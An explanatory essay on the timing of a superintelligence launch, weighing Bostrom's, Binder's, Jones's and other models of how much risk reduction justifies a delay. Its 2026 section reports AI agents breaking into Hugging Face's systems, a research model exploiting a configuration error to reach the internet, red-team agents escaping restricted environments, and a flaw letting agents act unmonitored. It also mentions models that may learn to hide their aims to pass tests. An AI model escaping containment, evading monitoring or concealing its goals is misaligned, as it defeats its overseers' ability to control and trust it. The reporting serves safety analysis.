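Bostrom considers the view that a life is complete at about 70 and further years add little. This view would favour the young, because an early launch would mainly endanger people who have not yet lived a complete life. He rejects it on the grounds that illness and loneliness make people tire of old age, and superintelligence might remove both. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

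### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In a more detailed version, Bostrom separates the years before developers can build such a system from the period between building it and releasing it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is built, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help with their work.

In one of Bostrom's schedules, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. A starting risk of 20% falls to 13.9% by the end of the first stage and 10.5% by the end of the second. The best pause is 1.3 years, ending when progress slows to 5% a year. It is the same length for a starting risk of 50%, which leaves a 26% chance of disaster at launch.

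Suppose that building the system would normally take five years, during which risk falls by 5% a year. If the planner could build it immediately, the best plan in the model would be to build it at once and then pause for 1.3 years before launching. The launch would come about four and a half years sooner than under normal development, at a risk of 10.5% instead of 9.4%. Bostrom summarises the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should hurry to build the system, then slow down before they deploy it.

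The slogan depends on two assumptions. The first is that hurrying doesn't reduce what researchers achieve later. In the model, the fast stage of safety work goes equally well whether researchers have had five years to prepare or none. The second is that developers will pause once they have the system, even though competition is likely to be fiercest then. If they hurry to build it and then skip the pause, everyone faces the full 20% risk.

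Bostrom recognises that pauses can go wrong. A pause that comes too early may discredit later ones, and a national ban with a military exemption may move the work into secret programmes. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, progress may be dangerously sudden afterwards. He prefers that a leading developer use its own lead for safety work, since such a pause ends when a rival catches up. But he puts the present leads at a few months, shorter than many of the pauses he calculates. Rival countries might instead agree to stop large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check compliance.

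He also adds safety tests, which give waiting an option value. The planner does not know the starting risk and gives equal weight to seven values from 1% to 99%. Each time research lowers the risk by a fifth, the system takes a test that it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. In the schedule above, testing delays the launch on average from 3.9 years to 5.1 years and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another schedule, where safety progress is faster in the middle years, testing makes the launch two years earlier because the planner no longer has to treat safe systems as if they might be dangerous.

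Across Bostrom's eight schedules, the tests raise expected value by at most 3.6%. The tests are weak, since a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes 80% of the time, only slightly less often than a system with a 10% chance. Better tests would be worth more if the planner acted on the results.

### The death rate in the model

Bostrom writes that 170,000 people die every day. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. His model has 2.5% dying each year, which would be about 205 million people.

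The gap arises because Bostrom gives everyone the same yearly chance of dying, set so that people live another 40 years on average. In reality, most deaths come in old age, so relatively few people alive today will die in the next decade and many more will die later. The model therefore overstates the deaths during a short delay more than threefold.

Replacing the 2.5% annual death rate with 0.75% would overcorrect, since people would then live another 133 years on average. A better approximation starts the rate at 0.75% and raises it by 3.7% a year as today's population ages, which keeps average remaining life at about 40 years. The table compares the best delays, assuming that risk falls by 10% a year, nobody discounts the future, and life becomes longer but no better.

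| Starting risk | 2.5% die each year | 0.75% die at first, then more |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now |
| 20% | 8 months | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 18.3 years |

The change matters most for moderate risks. At a starting risk of 20%, it lengthens the delay from a few months to more than eight years. At 5%, it makes no difference, because even at today's death rate, waiting is worthwhile only if the risk is above 6%.

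The correction matters less if life after the launch is twice as good and ρ is 3%, because the main loss from waiting is then the better life that people miss. The best delay rises from zero to about two years with a starting risk of 20%, and from 6.7 to about ten years with a starting risk of 50%. In the detailed schedule, the best pause with a starting risk of 20% would still be 1.3 years, because it ends when safety progress slows. The case for a short pause just before deployment is therefore more robust than the case for launching almost at once.

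Bostrom tests other death rates, but only for the time after developers have built the system. If medicine cut the death rate to the level he expects after a successful launch, the best pause starting from a 50% risk in the first schedule would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 years with ρ at 1.5%. Critics objected that he gives no probability to such progress without superintelligence. He agreed that better longevity medicine would justify waiting longer, but noted that progress has been slow.

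### The same rule for humanity's survival

In 2021, Damon Binder published a simpler model that asks when to deploy a superintelligent system if the goal is humanity's survival. Waiting makes the system safer, but it also leaves humanity exposed to other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which the system might prevent. The best time to deploy is when the risk of deployment has fallen to:

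background risk ÷ (background risk + rate of safety progress)

In Binder's example, the background extinction risk is 0.1% a year and safety progress cuts the risk from deploying AI by 10% a year, so humanity should deploy when the deployment risk has fallen to about 1%. Starting from 20%, that takes about 29 years. Bostrom's rule for existing people has almost the same form, but it uses deaths from all causes instead of extinction. His wait is 8 months rather than 29 years mostly because his yearly loss from waiting is 2.5%, compared with Binder's 0.1%.

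The reasoning in *Astronomical Waste* implies waiting about 160 years before launching superintelligence, if there were a billion good years ahead and no background risk, and if safety research could keep cutting the launch risk by 10% a year.

Binder also noticed that actors who care mainly about their own survival will deploy too early. A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would deploy once the risk of doing so fell to about 9%. A new safety technique that lowers the risk from 12% to 8% could prompt this government to deploy, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk was 1%. Publishing the technique might therefore make everyone less safe.

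### Whether possible people count

The philosopher David Thorstad has challenged the view that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. His argument does not require ignoring future people. Suppose each century carries the same chance of extinction and is equally good if humanity survives it. If that chance is one in six, Ord's estimate for this century, humanity can expect about 600 more years. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point then adds about six years of expected wellbeing, far fewer than ten million.

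Even removing all of this century's risk adds only one century's worth of wellbeing, whatever the level of risk, because a higher risk leaves more to remove but also shortens the future that would be saved. If each century were better than the last by a fixed amount, the gain would be about six times the wellbeing of the present century, which is still not astronomical.

Restoring the huge numbers requires an argument that the danger is temporary. Thorstad finds the usual arguments for this weak, though Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the latest version of their model answers his criticism of it. The earlier point about uncertain long-run risk also applies here, since even a 1% chance of reaching a safe state that lasts a billion years gives humanity an expected future of ten million years. Superintelligence is one of the technologies that might end the danger, so an advocate of the 2003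 argument has a reason to want it eventually, once it is safe enough.

The person-affecting objection to *Astronomical Waste* is that failing to create future people wrongs nobody, just as a couple who decide not to have a child have not wronged that child. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that creating new happy people is not obviously altruistic while existing people are suffering. Another thought that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends.

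The strict person-affecting view has its own difficulty, which Parfit described. A policy that uses up natural resources changes who meets whom and therefore which children are born. If the people born a century later are poor but have lives worth living, the view implies that the policy harmed none of them, since they would not otherwise exist. Few people accept that the policy is harmless.

Another consequence, according to a critic in the same discussion, is that any earlier generation should have risked all later ones for a slim chance of immortality. For 1,400 years of life, a chance of just over 3% would have been enough.

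A small departure from the strict view makes the acceptable delay much longer. One commenter reran the model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. If the starting risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, they could wait almost 11 years instead of 8 months, even at Bostrom's high death rate. The chance of extinction at launch would fall from 18.6% to 6.4%. Someone who gives future generations even modest weight should therefore reject the shortest delays in Bostrom's tables.

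### Consent, children and misuse

Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient decides for herself whether to have an operation, but whoever launches superintelligence decides for billions of others. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent first, though not everyone, since requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. A LessWrong commenter similarly complains that the analysis leaves the decision to a social planner instead of the patient.

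Bostrom replied to the commenter that people can study the consequences of a choice regardless of who should make it. He also expects the actual decision process to be neither ideal nor fully legitimate, so it is useful to know which outcome to push for. His reply answers the objection that the calculation assumes a dictator, but it doesn't justify a launch that most people oppose, and the surgery comparison makes this easy to overlook.

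Häggström also doubts that the model captures what people want. He thinks the average person, offered a thousand-year life in return for even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse, would dismiss the offer as absurd. Many people want their children to have good lives and humanity to continue after them. Bostrom argues that concern for children favours a later launch and concern for elderly parents an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel. This argument cannot apply to people not yet born, because they have no vote in his model and no elderly parents to save. Bostrom accepts that the wish for humanity to continue belongs in an analysis of existential risk, which he has left for future work.

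Bostrom and one critic also disagree about how much governments care about the future. The critic pointed out that climate policy looks decades ahead and that nuclear waste policies aim for containment over hundreds of years. Bostrom answered that governments spend much more on current citizens and leave large debts to later ones. Both are right, but a government that favours its present citizens can still care whether future citizens exist at all.

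Other commenters noted that the worst outcome in the model is death. A misaligned system, or a small group controlling an obedient one, might keep people alive in misery with no means of escape. A successful launch might also give the long lives to only a few. If half the population gets 1,400 years and the rest gain nothing, the average is 720 years, and the break-even risk falls only from 97% to 94%. Averaging makes this change look small, even though the half who gain nothing would bear the full risk.

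Häggström's last worry is misuse. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a position that Bostrom can defend as a harmless exercise when challenged, while others read it as advice to hurry. Bostrom states in the paper that it supports no particular policy, and he told the forum that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks the view may be one part of a more complicated ethics, and worth studying separately for that reason. But he conceded that people may well quote the paper in the way his critics fear.

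The abstract makes this more likely. It begins with the risky operation and doesn't mention a "person-affecting stance" until the next sentence. Marginal Revolution, a popular economics blog, reproduced the abstract in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), and many of its readers would not recognise that the term leaves out everyone not yet born.

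## What a year's delay is worth under each method

OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed some of their work in 2026 on safety grounds, mostly for a few weeks at a time. A year's delay would be worthwhile only if it made a catastrophe sufficiently less likely, and the reduction required differs widely between Jones's and Bostrom's models.

### The delays of 2026

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (the training stage that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. Its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), engineers used the time to make the company's research systems more secure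 and monitor more of its training. The monitoring increases the computing needed for the work it covers by roughly a fifth.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, this time for 11 days, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September.

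Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, is moving more than 100 other employees, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

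Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants American law to require 60 to 90 days. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, noted in September that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. Amodei himself opposes a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), by contrast, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls for pausing AI research as soon as possible and then negotiating with China.

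Outsiders also have trouble checking what a company has delayed. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knows when it originally planned to start pretraining. It still accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company mentioned the delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

OpenAI promises to slow or stop whenever continuing would pose an "unacceptable safety risk". Anthropic likewise required a higher standard of safety before it would train its next model. A developer can use such thresholds to decide when to stop, but not to work out how many months of delay a given reduction in risk is worth. In its August announcement, OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no discount rate or estimate of the risk removed.

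### How far the risk would have to fall

The break-even risk reduction is the smallest drop in the probability of catastrophe that would justify a given delay. Suppose a developer will release a powerful AI system now or in a year, and releasing it now has a 5% chance of killing everyone.

Take Jones's second model again, with η at 2 and growth of 10% instead of 2%. At a discount rate of 2%, including mortality, a safe release now makes the future worth about 17 units more than having no AI. Waiting a year gives up 3.9% of that gain:

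(1 − e^(−0.04)) × (1 ÷ 0.04 − 1 ÷ 0.12) = 0.65

One unit equals a year's consumption today. The delay costs each person 0.65 units, equivalent to about $26,000. A release in a year's time would put a future worth about 335 units at risk, so the delay breaks even if it lowers the risk of losing that future by about 0.2 percentage points (0.65 divided by 335).

That figure assumes almost no starting risk. If the starting risk is 5%, waiting has another benefit, because everyone is sure to live through the year before the release. Releasing immediately would put about 6.6 more units at risk than releasing later, and 5% of 6.6 is 0.33. This reduces the net loss from waiting to 0.32 and the break-even to about 0.1 points.

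In Bostrom's undiscounted 2026 model, waiting is worthwhile if the yearly fall in risk is greater than:

m0 × (1 − p) − m1

Here p is the risk of an immediate launch, and m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful one. The first term is the share of people who die during the wait but would have survived the launch. The second, 1 ÷ 1,400, is the benefit of the year people live while waiting, as a share of the 1,400 years they hope to gain.

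At Bostrom's death rate of 2.5%: (0.025 × 0.95) − 0.0007 = 2.3 points

At the actual rate of about 0.75%: (0.0075 × 0.95) − 0.0007 = 0.64 points

*Astronomical Waste* argues that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth ten million years of delay. On that reasoning, a one-year delay is justified if it reduces the risk by at least a ten-millionth of a percentage point. With pure time preference at rate ρ, the reduction must be much larger, because a year's delay lowers the value of the whole future by ρ.

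| Method | Break-even with almost no starting risk (points) | Break-even with a 5% starting risk (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, AI only makes people richer, discount rate 0.5% | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Same, discount rate 2% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Same, discount rate 4% | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Jones, AI also halves mortality, discount rate 2% before release | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Bostrom's 2026 model, 2.5% die each year | 2.4 | 2.3 |
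| Bostrom's 2026 model, 0.75% die each year | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| *Astronomical Waste*, ρ of zero | 0.0000001 | 0.0000001 |
| *Astronomical Waste*, Stern's ρ of 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *Astronomical Waste*, Nordhaus's ρ of 1.5% | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| American agencies' fixed rates of 3% and 7% | No finite figure | No finite figure |
| Liability | No figure | No figure |

If AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, the fixed agency rates of 3% and 7% put no limit on the present value of the loss from a year's delay. The delay leaves consumption about 8% lower in every later year, so the loss grows with consumption, faster than either rate discounts it. The Ramsey formula avoids this problem because its discount rate rises with growth. With η at 2, the growth term alone is 20%.

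Liability gives no figure for society because no one could collect damages after extinction. For a smaller disaster, it gives only what a delay is worth to the developer. Suppose a company has assets of $200 billion and would earn an extra $10 billion by releasing now, and a disaster would bankrupt it. Releasing at a 5% risk leaves it with $199.5 billion on average. Waiting would leave it equally well off if the delay cut the risk to 0.25%, a reduction of 4.75 percentage points.

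All these figures compare a release now with a release next year, but the best choice may be neither. If AI only makes people richer and the starting risk is 5%, Jones's planner would rather never release the system at a discount rate of 0.5% or 2%, because the highest risks the planner would accept at those rates are about 2.2% and 4.9%, respectively.

### Which assumptions matter most

The rate of pure time preference (ρ) affects the break-even risk reduction, the smallest reduction that would justify a year's delay, more than any other assumption, but only when the analyst counts a very long future. In the *Astronomical Waste* calculation, raising ρ from zero to 1.5% multiplies the break-even by about 15 million. Someone who counts all future generations but discounts their wellbeing at 1.5% should require a larger risk reduction from a year's delay than someone who counts only people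 alive today and uses the actual death rate.

The break-even also depends on the length of the future. If humanity can expect only about 600 more years, as in Thorstad's example, one year is a 600th of the future, and the break-even is about 0.16 points even if ρ is zero.

Among the models with larger break-evens, the assumed benefit of AI matters more than the discount rate. Raising the discount rate from 0.5% to 4% in Jones's model lifts the break-even from 0.03 to 0.14 points. Assuming that AI also halves mortality lifts it from 0.10 to 0.56, close to Bostrom's 0.64 at the actual death rate. The two models differ in most other respects, so their results seem to differ mainly because of the assumption about whether AI will keep people alive.

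The curvature of utility (η) matters about as much as health. Lowering η from 2 to 1 raises the break-even in Jones's model from 0.10 to 0.64 points at a 2% discount rate, even with no effect on mortality.

Impatience can raise or lower Bostrom's break-even. At the actual death rate, a ρ of 3% lowers it from 0.64 to 0.49 points if superintelligence only lengthens life. If superintelligence also makes life twice as good, the same ρ raises the break-even to 2.0.

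These differences lead to very different launch dates. Suppose the risk starts at 5% and falls by a tenth each year. Jones's planner, with η at 2, a discount rate of 2% and no health gains, should wait about 14 years, until the risk is about 1.2%. Bostrom's planner should launch at once, even at the actual death rate. Both planners assume the same danger and speed of safety research, but they differ on what benefits a delay would postpone.

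### What a year of tests would add

A delay can also show whether a particular system is dangerous. Suppose that 1 in 20 systems would certainly kill everyone and the other 19 are harmless, but the developer cannot tell which kind it has. During the year, tests catch some share of the fatal systems and never raise a false alarm. If engineers can repair a faulty system as soon as they catch it, the year is worthwhile when the tests catch at least this share:

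| Method | Share of fatal systems the tests must catch |
|---|---|
| Jones, AI only makes people richer, discount rate 2% | 2% |
| Bostrom, 0.75% die each year | 13% |
| Bostrom, 2.5% die each year | 47% |

Now suppose that nobody can repair the faulty system and nobody ever builds another. For Jones's planner, the year's delay is still worthwhile if tests catch as little as about 2% of faulty systems, because a future without AI is worth 95% as much as one with it. In Bostrom's model, even a perfect test would not justify the delay, because it would give each person an average of two more years of life (5% of 40), while the delay would take away about nine.

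The outcome in Bostrom's model therefore depends much more on whether developers can eventually repair what they find than on how quickly they do it. At the actual death rate, a repair that takes ten years raises the necessary share only from 13% to about 14%.

The delays of 2026 show that developers can fix or work around some faults quickly. Within 11 days, OpenAI closed the escape routes its agents had found, and within two months it replaced GPT-6.1 Astra. An engineer can check that a patch closes a hole in a network, but if a model has learned to hide what it is trying to do, it may pass the next test only because it has learned to hide better.

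### How much risk a delay removes

Nobody has measured how much a year of safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe. Bostrom's rates of safety progress are assumptions that he chose to explore the possibilities.

The pauses also produced evidence about security flaws. UA.News reports that Anthropic has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a separate review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

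A count of repaired flaws doesn't show how much the probability of extinction has fallen, because most of the flaws may have had nothing to do with a catastrophe, and one that the engineers missed could matter more than all the rest. Discovering a serious flaw can also raise people's estimate of the risk, even though repairing it makes the system safer. A developer could get a better measure, though of only one kind of danger, by running the same escape tests before and after a pause. If agents escaped in 10 of 100 attempts before and 2 of 100 after, the pause would have closed most of the routes those agents could find.

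Experts disagree about how fast the risk could fall. Amodei thinks the right choices can make it "very small". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland thinks reaching a very small risk would take many years of slower development, and doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with confidence how to align superintelligence with human goals. Lowering a 5% risk to 0.5% takes about 22 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, but just over three years if it halves each year.

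Even rough guesses about how fast the risk falls can settle some comparisons. If the risk starts at 5% and falls by 1% of its level a year, a year's delay removes 0.05 percentage points. That is enough for Jones's planner at the lowest discount rate, but not at 2% or 4%. A 10% fall removes 0.5 points, which is enough in all three cases where AI only makes people richer, but slightly too little where AI also saves lives. If the risk halves, the delay removes 2.5 points, which is enough in every case for which the table gives a figure.

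A higher starting risk makes the case for waiting much stronger. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth in a year, it drops by 2 percentage points, and the delay is just barely worthwhile even at Bostrom's inflated death rate. In Jones's model without health gains, waiting is better at that level of risk even if the year brings no safety progress, because it postpones the danger. People who disagree about delay may therefore disagree more about the starting risk than about ethics.

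A postponement can delay AI capabilities by much less than its own length. Lifland estimates from his modelling that Anthropic's six-week postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If the benefits are also delayed by only two or three days, the break-even at the actual death rate is about 0.004 percentage points, or 1 in 23,000. If they are delayed by the full six weeks, it is about 0.07 percentage points.

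A rule requiring a waiting period before each new model can be used to help build the next has a larger effect, because the waits add up. Lifland estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. If medical benefits were delayed by the same amount, the rule would have to lower the risk by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points to justify the delay in Bostrom's model at the actual death rate. In Jones's model without health gains, at a 2% discount rate, a reduction of 0.03 to 0.04 percentage points would be enough.

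Competition complicates these figures. If a rival releases an equally capable and equally dangerous system on the original date, a developer's delay neither makes the world safer nor deprives it of the benefits, and the cost falls mainly on the developer and its shareholders. The delay does harm if the rival is less careful, which is Amodei's worry about authoritarian states. He says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a year's delay by American developers alone could erase that lead.

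A planned one-year delay may also last longer. Bostrom warns that people may discount the near future far more steeply than the distant future, and so postpone the launch again whenever its date arrives. He adds that this can happen even if everyone's preferences are consistent over time, because each new group of healthy, middle-aged leaders may prefer to wait a few more decades. Whoever orders a delay could state in advance how much safer the system should be after a year, and justify any extension by how much risk another year would remove.
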